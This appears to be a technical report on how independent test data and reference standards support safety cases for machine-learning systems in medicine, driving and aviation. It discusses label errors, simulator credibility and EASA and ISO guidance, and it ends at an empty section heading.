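Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that one good external result does not justify calling a model "externally valid", because its performance will vary as patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. They want researchers to test models in many places and over time to learn how much performance varies. Futoma and colleagues (2020) argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* that demanding models that work everywhere can lead hospitals to overlook ones that would be useful locally.

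Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly afterwards. One of their reasons is that developers now update models often, so an external result may describe a version that is no longer in use. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), co-author Nigam Shah makes an exception for models based on biology alone, which should work the same way for everyone.

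Test results for the Epic model support the critics. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), external tests of its first version produced AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. A hospital that had read only the best of these results would have badly misjudged what to expect. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) found that, for predicting outcomes in intensive care, simple models trained on a hospital's own data often did better there than complex models trained elsewhere.

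The variation between hospitals can also be much larger than the error bars at any one of them. Epic's second version had AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at the four sites, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.01. The mean is 0.87 and the standard deviation between sites is 0.046. If the four were a random sample of hospitals and AUCs followed a normal distribution, the 95% range for the next hospital would be

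0.87 ± 3.18 × 0.046 × √(1 + 1/4) ≈ 0.87 ± 0.16

The range runs from 0.71 to a perfect score. The multiplier is 3.18 because the sample contains only four hospitals. Testing at more hospitals would narrow the range, but testing more patients at the same four would hardly change it. A manufacturer that pooled all 227,091 visits into one average would hide the uncertainty that matters most to a new customer. *TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for assessing medical AI, therefore recommends reporting results for each site separately.

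Local testing has its own weaknesses. A small hospital may see too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely, as Indiana's 39 pneumonia images show. A model can also score well on a local test by using shortcuts specific to that hospital. At Mount Sinai, recognising the emergency department's X-ray machines would have raised a model's score, and the fault might have surfaced only after the hospital replaced the machines. Repeated testing would then detect the drop in performance, but only after some patients had received wrong results. Wong, Currey and colleagues also note that health systems commonly put sepsis models into service without testing them on their own patients.

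The critics are right that a pass at one outside site is weak evidence that a model will work at the next, but a failure is far more informative. If a manufacturer claims that its model works at any hospital, failing one fair test at an ordinary hospital refutes the claim. DeGrave and colleagues needed only one external data set to show that an AUC of 0.992 greatly overstated a model's performance. A manufacturer should find such faults before it sells the model and customers begin local tests.

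The two kinds of test therefore support different claims in a safety case. Results from several outside sites, reported one by one, support the decision to release the model and show buyers how much its performance varies between sites. The claim that it is safe at a particular hospital also needs a test on that hospital's recent patients, with the threshold the hospital will use. Ideally, staff don't see the model's alerts during this test. Alerts may prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis, which would make the model seem more accurate than it is. A car maker can run a similar test in each new town by running the stop-sign detector in the background while a human drives, then comparing its detections with a survey of the town's signs.

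## Where may test inputs and correct answers come from?

Footage from a new town is useful for testing only if somebody knows where its stop signs are. Medical researchers use the term "reference standard" for the method that supplies the correct answers. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that reporting guidance recommends this term over "ground truth" when labels can be uncertain. The advice is sensible because a test score measures agreement with the reference standard, which has errors of its own.

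### Measurements, outcomes and opinions

| Reference standard | Example | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical measurement | A surveyor records every stop sign in a town | Slow, and soon out of date |
| Second sensor | Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, checks a camera's estimate | Can fail in the same weather as the camera |
| Later outcome | A biopsy, or two years without a cancer diagnosis | Missing for many patients |
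| Expert panel | Several radiologists read each scan separately | Depends on who sits on the panel |
| Single annotator | One trained worker draws a box around each sign | Nobody notices the worker's habits |
| Another model | A larger network labels the footage | Can share mistakes with the model under test |

A great advantage of a survey is that it doesn't depend on anyone looking at the test images, so it will include a sign that a hedge hides in every frame. People labelling the footage could not mark that sign. Lidar is nearly as independent of the camera in good weather, but *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists heavy rain, fog and snow among the conditions in which lidar performs poorly. A camera most needs checking in those conditions.

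Outcomes such as biopsy results can settle questions on which experts disagree, but doctors usually take biopsies only from patients whose scans look suspicious. A test set made up of biopsied patients leaves out the cancers that doctors missed. If the model tends to miss the same ones, its measured sensitivity will be too high.

Where no measurement or outcome exists, developers rely on opinions. For *Ran Score* (2026), six chest radiologists independently labelled 450 radiology reports, and a finding needed the agreement of at least four. Voting works well against random slips. If five readers each make unrelated mistakes in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in about 0.9%. But if all five learned the same mistaken rule, and that rule gives the wrong answer in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in the full 10%.

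*Ran Score* also excluded uncertain cases, which makes a test easier. The breast-cancer study cites earlier work in which the measured accuracy of pathology AI depended heavily on which readers were on the panel.

A new panel's labels may be no better than the old ones. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found systematic disagreement between a public collection's labels and other readings of the same images. Three readers then graded the images again, without seeing the original labels, the AI's output or one another's ratings. The study describes the result as "a competing expert reference, not a demonstrated improvement" and repeats its analysis with both sets of labels. A safety case could also evaluate the model against both sets. If the model passes with one set and fails with the other, the safety case should justify relying on either one.

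### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

Standard machine-learning test sets contain wrong labels, though researchers long treated the labels as correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked ten of these sets, covering images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged labels to which a trained model assigned a low probability. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, or each of a sample of flagged examples for the two largest sets. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches, and was about 6% for ImageNet.

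Later work suggests that the ImageNet figure was too low. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) labelled the same 50,000 images from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. The two teams defined errors differently, which may explain some of the gap. But the earlier method could only find errors that the algorithm had flagged, so it would tend to miss mistakes that models had learned to repeat.

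In road images, the most common labelling error is an unlabelled object. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled four collections, including KITTI, a set of German street scenes, in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026). The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Most of the additions were small, unclear or in areas that the original labellers had deliberately ignored. Of the missing objects, 961 were at least 40 pixels high and had a class that at least 80% of annotators agreed on, which is equal to 2.4% of the original total.

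Missing labels can make a dangerous detector look safe. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom the labellers marked 900. A detector finds 890 of those and 10 of the unmarked 100. The measured miss rate is 10 of 900, or 1.1%, but the true rate is 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The 10 unmarked pedestrians that the detector found also count as false alarms.

### What wrong labels do to a score

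Suppose a model decides whether each of 10,000 images contains a stop sign. The model is wrong about 100 images (1%), and the labels are wrong for 300 (3%). If the mistakes are unrelated, they coincide in about three images, where the model and the label agree on the wrong answer. The model therefore disagrees with the label on about 97 + 297 = 394 images, and appears to be wrong on about 4% of them all.

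Now suppose a second model has learned the labellers' mistakes, perhaps because the labellers never marked the stop signs that road workers hold up. It repeats all 300 wrong labels and makes 100 mistakes on the other cases. Its measured error rate is 1%, but it is wrong in 4% of cases. A team that compared the two models' test scores would choose the worse model.

Let d be the share of cases in which the model disagrees with the labels, and l the share of labels that are wrong. The model's true error rate, e, must satisfy

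|d − l| ≤ e ≤ d + l

The lower limit holds because a model that agrees with a wrong label is wrong. If a team measures a 1% error rate against labels of which 3% are wrong, its model must be wrong in at least 2% of cases. To support a 5% limit with those labels, without knowing which are wrong, the team would need a measured error rate of 2% or less.

RVL-CDIP, a standard test of document classifiers, consists of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into categories such as letter, memo and invoice. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) describe how seven students spent about two years checking every label. The students judged 10.5% of the labels faulty, with 9.0% plainly wrong and 1.5% on pages that fitted more than one category. Yet the best published model disagrees with the labels on only 1.2% of the test pages. If the test pages have the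 same share of wrong labels as the whole collection, that model must be wrong on at least 7.8% of them.

Some pages in the collection contain only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of these are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements, including the 11 that had other labels. Duplicates make such patterns easier to learn, since about 35% of the test pages have a near-copy in the training data.

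More capable models may be more prone to reproducing label errors. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on ImageNet's mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often.

Fresh inputs labelled by the same process are therefore only partly independent of the training data. If a team trains a detector on footage from Leeds and tests it on footage from Cardiff labelled by the same contractor, the test will show whether the detector works on new streets, but not whether the contractor's instructions were wrong. A new test set may even contain old labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traces errors in tests of language models to earlier tests from which developers had copied the answers unchanged.

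The team could ask different people to relabel a random sample of the images using the safety requirement instead of the contractor's instructions. This would show roughly how many labels are wrong and how often the model's output matches the wrong labels.

Hard test cases need more checking than ordinary ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined 1,892 ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those that annotators could decide on, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11% of images overall. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of one object that no model recognised, which is the kind of failure a tester hopes to find. Testers who collect a detector's failures, as Sahu and Carlan recommend, should therefore check each label before adding the image to a test set or asking the developers to fix the fault.

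### When the model influences the answers

Incorporation bias arises when the output of the model under test affects the reference standard. Developers often show labellers the model's answers and ask them to correct the mistakes, because this is faster than labelling each image from scratch. Suppose a model is wrong on 60 of 1,000 scans and the labellers overlook half of these mistakes. The measured error rate is then 3%, although the true rate is 6%.

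Penquitt and colleagues tested how strongly a suggested label influences annotators by collecting some labels with a proposed class on the screen and some without. Annotators tended to confirm the proposal. The effect was clear for kitchen objects in everyday photographs but weak or absent in the driving dataset KITTI, perhaps because a car is easier to recognise than a half-hidden utensil.

Suggestions from a model can also correct annotators' mistakes. Volkov and colleagues cite a trial on difficult images where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators. In about half of the cases, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together label better than either alone, though they acknowledge that suggestions may sway annotators. The trial does not show how many of the changes corrected mistakes and how many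 were made because the model persuaded the annotators. For a safety test, the suggestions should at least come from a model unrelated to the one under test.

A subtler bias arises when reviewers recheck only the cases where the model and the label disagree. Suppose 30 of 1,000 labels are wrong. The model repeats 20 of these mistakes, gets the other 10 cases right and makes 10 mistakes elsewhere. Reviewers check the 20 disagreements, correct 10 labels in the model's favour and report a model error rate of 1%. The true rate is 3%, because they didn't check the 20 cases where the model repeated the label's mistake.

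*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) traces apparent errors by language models to the model, the grading software or a faulty question or answer. This is a good way to find broken questions. But rechecking only apparent errors can raise a model's score but not lower it, so an assessor should also ask for a random sample of the cases the model appeared to get right.

Labels made by another model raise the same concern. Abbaspour and colleagues report that car developers use large "offline" models to label footage because labelling by hand is expensive. An offline model can be more accurate than the detector in the car because it can use lidar and later frames, in which a distant sign is closer. It still makes errors, which are hard for reviewers to find because they are unpredictable. If the developers trained both models on labels from the same contractor, both may miss stop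 signs held by road workers, in which case the test will not detect the error.

Using models to check the labels has had mixed results. Guo used two vision-language models to audit a collection of difficult photographs, and they flagged 4% of the labels as wrong, while a person working without suggestions flagged 10%. Automatic checks also work poorly when the errors follow a pattern. Larson and Leach found that a model trained on RVL-CDIP's faulty labels gave those labels high confidence, so their students had to read every page.

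### Synthetic and simulated inputs

Nobody has to label simulated scenes by hand, because the program that draws a pedestrian also records where the pedestrian is. A simulator can also produce scenes that would be dangerous or very expensive to film, such as a child running in front of a car.

Forms of synthetic data differ in how much they add to real data. Testing a model on a rotated or brightened copy of a real X-ray shows whether it tolerates such changes, but adds no new patients. A simulator adds scenes that follow the rules its engineers wrote. A generative model learns from real examples and produces similar ones, which are likely to lack whatever the real examples lack.

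Suppose a hospital trains a generator on its archive, which contains 12 patients with a rare disease, and uses it to make 1,000 scans of the disease. A diagnostic model recognises 950 of them. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, but the 1,000 scans are variations on 12 patients. If the disease looks different in a thirteenth patient, the synthetic scans are unlikely to show it. If the developers also trained the diagnostic model on the same 12 patients, the test is hardly independent of the training data.

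In its 2026 draft, IMDRF is cautious for similar reasons. It accepts that synthetic data can protect privacy and help with rare diseases, but warns that such data may not reflect the complexity of real use. It considers it especially uncertain whether synthetic data can replace human data in validation studies. It asks manufacturers to document how they made the data, justify each use and consider tagging synthetic records from the start so that nobody mistakes them for real ones. Regulators in different countries differ on whether they accept synthetic data at all.

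Simulated data are most convincing when the result depends on something engineers understand well without the training data. Geometry determines how long a sign stays in view at 50 kilometres an hour, and a simulator can calculate that time reliably. But whether a neural network recognises a real child in a camera image taken in low sun depends on skin, cloth, glare and the lens, and the simulator may model these wrongly in ways that nobody has measured.

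Failures in simulation are usually more informative than passes. If a detector misses a realistic-looking simulated pedestrian, the developers have a specific weakness to investigate on a test track. They still don't know whether a detector that finds the simulated pedestrian would find a real one.

### SMIRK, a safety case built in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an experimental braking system trained and tested in a commercial driving simulator. SMIRK's radar picks out objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a second network, the "safety cage", rejects objects that look unlike the training data. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes. The operational design domain is a rural road with one pedestrian or object and no other traffic.

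The developers simulated eight human figures and five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes. They simulated each human figure in 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, and put it in only one data set. Three figures and the cylinder went into the development data, and two figures into the internal test data. The verification data contained a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model led the verification, which used 208,884 images.

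| Requirement | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the pedestrian in at least 93% of images within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses the pedestrian in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector needed the safety cage to meet the limit on false detections, but the cage also rejected some correct detections of pedestrians. It added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker. The miss rate for the worker rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, probably because nobody in the training data wore similar clothes. This would matter on a real road, because once SMIRK rejects an object, the object stays rejected for the rest of the encounter. The overall results meet every requirement, and the problem is visible only when the results are broken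 down by pedestrian figure.

The developers also ran the complete system through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, four of them with the construction worker. SMIRK began to brake in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres ahead, and the car's speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. An assessor should ask why the car slowed so little, since it was about a second away from the pedestrian and a second of hard braking normally reduces speed by several metres per second.

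Even the simulator's exact labels were not always useful. In one image, the correct box was much larger than the part of the pedestrian a person would notice, probably because a single pixel of the body was visible below an arm. The detector drew a box around only the noticeable part, and the test counted this as a false detection.

These results support the claim that SMIRK meets its requirements for new pedestrian figures in this simulator. They provide very little evidence about its performance on real roads, because the training and verification images share the same rendering software, simulated camera and scenery. The background barely changes except for the clouds, and every pedestrian moves in a straight line. All the pedestrians also have the same radar signature, so the tests cannot show whether the radar would detect a small child as reliably as an adult.

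The evidence that SMIRK avoids needless braking is even weaker. In real footage, any bin, shadow or dog could cause the detector to make a mistake, but the developers added only plain shapes to SMIRK's simulated world. They acknowledge this limit and state that SMIRK is intended only for simulators. Its safety case is useful mainly as a complete, public example of the method. A team putting a similar system in a car could reuse the requirements and test scenarios, but would need verification images from real roads.

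### Is the simulator credible?

The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) allow a manufacturer to use simulation as evidence if it shows that the simulation is credible. The credibility assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the system and its operational design domain.

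The manufacturer first describes what the simulation is for and where it stops being valid. The manufacturer then checks the software for programming and calculation errors and identifies which inputs affect the results most. Finally, it compares simulated results with physical tests, using measures and limits of acceptable error that suit the safety claim.

For a system like SMIRK, the manufacturer might repeat 40 of the simulated encounters on a test track with a moving dummy. If the detector first recognises the dummy at an average of 71 metres in simulation but 62 metres on the track, the simulator makes the system look better than it is. The comparison should also match the encounters one by one. A system that fails 5 of 40 encounters in both settings may fail different ones in each, and then the failure rates match only by luck. Comparisons made on a clear day support using the simulator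 for clear days but not for fog.

Test results from one simulator may not hold in another simulator or in the real world. Stocco and colleagues (2022), cited in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, tested a small-scale self-driving car and its simulated counterpart, and found that many results carried over but important differences remained. Some of SMIRK's developers had earlier run very similar scenarios in two industrial simulators and obtained considerably different results. At least one of those simulators must therefore have been wrong about some scenarios, but the simulated results alone could not show which.

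Self-driving companies now also test with learned world models, which are neural networks trained on recorded driving to generate the images a car would see after each action. These images look far more realistic than SMIRK's scenery, and they change when the car brakes or turns, which recorded footage cannot do. But a world model is a generative model, so the safety argument must also cover its training footage. If that footage came from the same fleet as the detector's training data, both may lack stop signs in heavy snow, and the world model's images of such a scene could be wrong.

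A team could reduce this problem by training the world model on footage from another fleet and holding back some real drives in rare conditions. It could then start the world model from the first few seconds of each held-back drive, give it the car's recorded actions, and run the detector on both the generated and the real images. If the detector misses the same signs in both, the team has some reason to trust the world model in those conditions. But the comparison needs real footage of snow, so the team still has to film some drives in snow.

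## Do aviation, automotive and industrial standards require independent test data?

Of the three industries, aviation has the most detailed provisions on independent test data. EASA, which certifies aircraft designs in the EU, expects developers to state how independent their test data are and to check the data against that statement. However, it lets developers choose the level of independence, and most of its texts on machine learning are still guidance or proposals. The main standards for road vehicles and industrial machines are voluntary and rely more on the manufacturer's own argument that its evidence is good enough.

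### The W-shaped process

Engineers traditionally draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other through tests of larger and larger parts until they have verified the whole system. A learned component needs a second V, because engineers first train and test a model on their own computers, then convert it for the aircraft and test it again. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software, drew up the resulting W-shaped process in a joint project that ended in 2020. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe its steps:

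1. Write the requirements for the component.
2. Collect and label the data, and create the training, tuning and test sets.
3. Choose the candidate models, the performance measures and the training software.
4. Train and tune models to find the best one.
5. Test that model on the test set.
6. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Test the converted model.
8. Check independently that the team used the data correctly throughout.
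9. Verify the requirements for the complete system.

Step 4 does not use the test set. The 2020 report was unclear about this, and Cima and colleagues correct it in a footnote. They allow a team to try several models on the test set, but only under careful control.

In its own guidance, EASA has the team use the same test set in steps 5 and 7. This makes sense because converting a model can change its behaviour, and a change is easiest to see on the same images. The team should still use the tuning data to choose between ways of compressing the model.

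### Choosing a level and writing it down

EASA's main text on the subject is Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. EASA sets objectives for each step of the W and suggests ways to meet them. Several of these concern the independence of test data:

- Under objective DA-04, the applicant records its requirements for the data, including "the level of independence between the training, validation and test data sets". EASA's "validation" data are the tuning data.
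- Under DM-06, the applicant divides the data into three separate sets that meet those requirements.
- Under DM-07, it verifies that they do. For safety-related applications, the test set should have no data point in common with the other two.
- If poor test results lead the team to change the data or the training, EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, and the team may need to create a new one.

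EASA expects independent test data, but the applicant decides what that means for its own system. EASA's glossary defines two data sets as independent if they share no data and have "a certain level of statistical independence", but it gives no minimum level.

The choice makes a large difference. One of EASA's use cases is a camera system, developed with Daedalean, that guides pilots to the runway. Suppose a team trains such a system on video of 200 approaches, ten to each of 20 runways. If the aircraft flies at 36 metres a second and the camera records 30 frames a second, a three-kilometre approach produces 2,500 frames.

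If the team assigns frames to the three sets at random, nearly every test frame will have a close neighbour in the training data, as with the stop-sign footage. Keeping each approach within one set tests the system on new flights to familiar runways, while keeping each runway within one set tests it on runways absent from the training data. In all three splits, the sets have no data points in common. The random split clearly fails the statistical half of EASA's definition, but an applicant could argue that either of the others provides "a certain level" of independence.

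In DM-07, EASA says that the test set should be allocated independently and explains this as having no common data point, without mentioning statistical independence. An applicant who read only that passage might adopt the weak reading and think the random split acceptable. To prevent this, the landing team could write its DA-04 requirement as "No runway in the test set appears in the training or tuning data."

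### Independent, but from the same distribution

EASA's glossary equates statistical independence with "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed), the standard statistical assumption that no data point influences another and that all of them come from the same distribution. In a safety case, these two conditions can conflict. A test on runways in another country, for example, may be highly independent of the training data precisely because its images come from a different distribution. EASA also defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, so its basic idea of a test does not include external data.

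In its guidance, EASA suggests checking whether data are representative by comparing one data set with another, such as the test set with the training set. But a close match is reassuring only if the training set itself represents the conditions of use. The two sets could match closely even if, for example, both lacked snow-covered runways.

Both problems become smaller if the team compares each set with the operational design domain instead. Suppose the domain includes every paved runway in Europe. The team could draw runways at random from a full list and assign some to training and others to testing. The two sets would then follow the same distribution and share no runway. Wadoux and colleagues proposed the same remedy for forest maps, using map squares instead of runways.

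EASA does expect the test set to cover the whole domain. In its final checks, it also asks that the performance evaluation cover all pairs of the parameters that define the domain. If this means every pair of values, the stop-sign detector's six features produce 183 pairs, such as dense fog with a half-hidden sign, compared with 1,728 combinations of all six features. Each test condition includes 15 pairs, so as few as 16 conditions could in principle be enough. Testing all pairs would catch a detector that fails when fog and an obstruction occur together, but could miss one that fails only when there is also low light.

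### Less independence for less critical systems

In a note to DA-04, EASA expects developers to apply the definition of independence strictly for more critical components. For less critical ones, it could accept, for example, a certain ratio of common data between the test set and the training and validation sets.

This is a strange requirement to relax. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of its training images right and 94% of new ones, and 20% of the test images are also in the training set. Its test score is 0.2 × 99.9% + 0.8 × 94% ≈ 95.2%, so it passes a 95% requirement despite getting only 94% of new images right. A computer can find and remove exact copies in minutes, so allowing them saves the developer almost no work. It would be far more useful to relax the requirements that are expensive to meet. For instance, the developer of a minor function might test on new approaches to familiar runways,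 while the developer of a major one would have to film new runways.

The note also conflicts with DM-07, under which test sets for safety-related applications should have no common data points. A component can be safety-related and still have low criticality, and EASA does not say which provision applies in that case.

Development assurance levels in aviation grade criticality from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to D, for those whose failure would have minor effects. EASA will at first reject applications with learned components at levels A or B, because it has little experience with such components and no accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. That leaves levels C and D for aircraft equipment, so a developer has to guess where between them the "strict application" ends.

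If an applicant meets the objectives only in part, EASA may still let it cover the remaining risk with an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor that checks the model's output and switches to a conventional backup system. If the landing team could film only 20 runways, it might argue that a monitor using satellite positioning would detect when the model had badly misplaced a runway. The monitor would need its own evidence, but its errors would be unlikely to come from the same gaps in the footage.

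### Why the mathematics does not replace the test set

EASA also asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning a proven limit on the difference between a model's error in training and its error in use. If such a limit could come from the training data alone, independent test data would matter less. One classical formula in EASA's paper puts the gap below

√([d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N)

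with probability 1 − δ. N is the number of training examples, and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. For d = 1 million, N = 10 million and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.55. A model with 1% errors in training could then be wrong 56% of the time in use, so the guarantee is worthless.

EASA acknowledges that for neural networks such limits are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data. In the meantime, it suggests limits calculated from test results, which don't depend on the model's complexity but need a large test set. Those calculations normally assume that the test cases are independent of one another and of the training data, so when 2,500 frames come from each approach, their number is a poor guide to how much the test has established.

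### A new airport, a bought model and a separate team

EASA calls data "external" if they come from outside the applicant's organisation, such as forecasts from a weather service. These data may still come from the same source as the training data, so they may not be external in the sense medical researchers use. EASA lists collecting data from a single source, and using different cameras in development and operation, among the possible causes of error that a developer should identify, but it does not require testing on data from another source.

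Moving an approved system to a new setting can require new data. In EASA's example, a function approved for one airport may need approval for another. The applicant then has to collect, label and divide data again to cover whatever differs in the new domain, and evaluate the model on the test set. Youssef and colleagues want each hospital to carry out similar local tests.

The objectives are hardest to apply to an off-the-shelf model. EASA drops the objective to divide the data into three sets, because the buyer creates only a test set. The buyer still has to state requirements for that set under DA-04, but may not know whether the seller trained the model on runways that are also in the test set. An assessor should ask for a list of the training sources and, if the seller refuses, treat the independence of the test as unproven.

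Independence can also refer to people. For assurance work, EASA defines it as a separation of responsibilities that ensures an objective evaluation. Under its guidance, the assurance level determines whether the applicant must meet an objective with independence, must meet it but doesn't need independence, or may decide whether to meet it. This controls who checks the work, but not who collects the test data. Under AMLAS, by contrast, the people who gather verification data should think differently from the developers.

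### When the guidance binds

EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. It can still become binding in practice, because EASA can refer to it in an individual certification project. One example is EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a "special condition", which is a rule for designs that the existing specifications do not adequately cover. It followed proposals to put neural networks in aircraft systems, and it adds to the specifications for small aeroplanes. In it, EASA asks the applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the concept paper. It cites Issue 01, from December 2021, so applicants need to ask EASA which issue applies to their project.

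In November 2025, EASA formally proposed general rules for AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, this is the first of two steps, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA lists "independence between data sets" among the proposed requirements, along with traceability, quality controls and labelling. The proposal would also forbid certified systems to keep learning in service and would at first limit how critical a learned system may be.

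The proposal would therefore make independence, now an objective in guidance, part of a regulatory framework. Its legal effect depends on the second step, which links the framework to existing aviation law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA was moving towards requirements for each domain.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal would extend the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human involvement and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error and produces much of its own training data as it acts, so splitting a fixed dataset into three sets no longer guarantees independence. Developers would need to hold back whole scenarios for testing, and perhaps test in a different simulator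 from the one used in training.

Even EASA's own advice can overlook the independence of test data. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions to put to applicants about how they selected, labelled and protected their data, and whether the data were representative. None covers how separate the test data were from the training data. An authority that used only these questions could miss that an applicant had randomly split neighbouring frames between the training and test sets.

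The same paper proposes a rule for AI tools. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need its own approval, but if a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output, the tool should be qualified to a level that fits the risk. Under this rule, a developer who uses a model to label test images would have to either check all the labels or show that the model is reliable enough.

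### The aviation industry's standard is still a draft

EASA relies on industry to work out many of the methods. It is waiting for a joint standard from EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, and SAE International, a US-based engineering organisation. The standard has a designation from each body, ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE (2026) calls it the first international standard on best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

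The joint committee began work on the standard in 2019. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from the same month by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Documents on use cases, supporting information and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

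The requirements in the consultation draft may change, and the published standard will not be binding by itself. An aviation standard usually gains force when the regulator recognises it as an acceptable way to comply, as EASA has done with an industry standard for conventional software. Most manufacturers then follow the standard because proposing an alternative takes more work.

Until then, an applicant can state a level of independence under DA-04 but has no officially accepted method for showing that the level is adequate. Werner and colleagues complain more generally that EASA's framework sets objectives but that there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. In the US, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes similar uncertainty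 about how to use and certify such systems with confidence.

### Road vehicles

The closest automotive equivalent to EASA's paper is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. It extends two older standards to AI in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design cannot handle the situation, such as when a detector misses faded stop signs. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a safety argument and treats data sets as products with their own life cycle, from requirements to maintenance. Abbaspour and colleagues based their framework for driving data on it.

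PAS stands for "publicly available specification", although ISO charges for the text. A PAS is provisional, and ISO must convert it into a full standard or withdraw it within six years. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, such as a car maker's contract with a supplier.

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), ISO's general vocabulary for AI, notes that test data are disjoint from training and tuning data. Two neighbouring video frames can meet that condition if one is used for training and the other for testing, so a supplier's promise of "disjoint test data" does little to ensure independence. The car maker should specify in the contract that test data come from different drives or towns than the training and tuning data.

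ISO 26262 is far more exact about the independence of the people who confirm that the safety work is sound, which it grades by hazard level. For the most hazardous functions, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. Requiring only "a certain level" of independence would be too vague for that assessor. A similar scale for data could run from separate frames to separate drives, towns and fleets, and car makers could tie each step to the same hazard levels.

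In the US, UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products, including self-driving cars. First published in 2020, it is built around the safety case. It lists topics that the safety case should address, including machine learning and the data behind it, and grades them from mandatory to recommended, but it doesn't set pass marks. The standard also calls for an independent assessment of the safety case. A manufacturer can choose how to divide the data but has to defend that choice to the assessor, who can hardly accept a test result without knowing what the test footage has in common with the training footage.

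The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems has more legal force. It applies to manufacturers that seek approval in countries that have adopted it, and requires them to present a safety case. This must set out claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk, for the authorities to examine. The EU's 2022 rules, which include checks on the credibility of simulations, take a similar approach.

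When a manufacturer must present a safety case, an assessor can reject weak test data even if no specific rule forbids them. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its detector is safe throughout a country, but tests it only on frames from the same drives as the training data. An assessor can reject the argument because the evidence supports a much narrower claim. The outcome depends heavily on the assessor, though, and one who doesn't ask how the manufacturer split the frames between training and testing may accept a 97% score that another would dismiss.

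### Industrial machines and spacecraft

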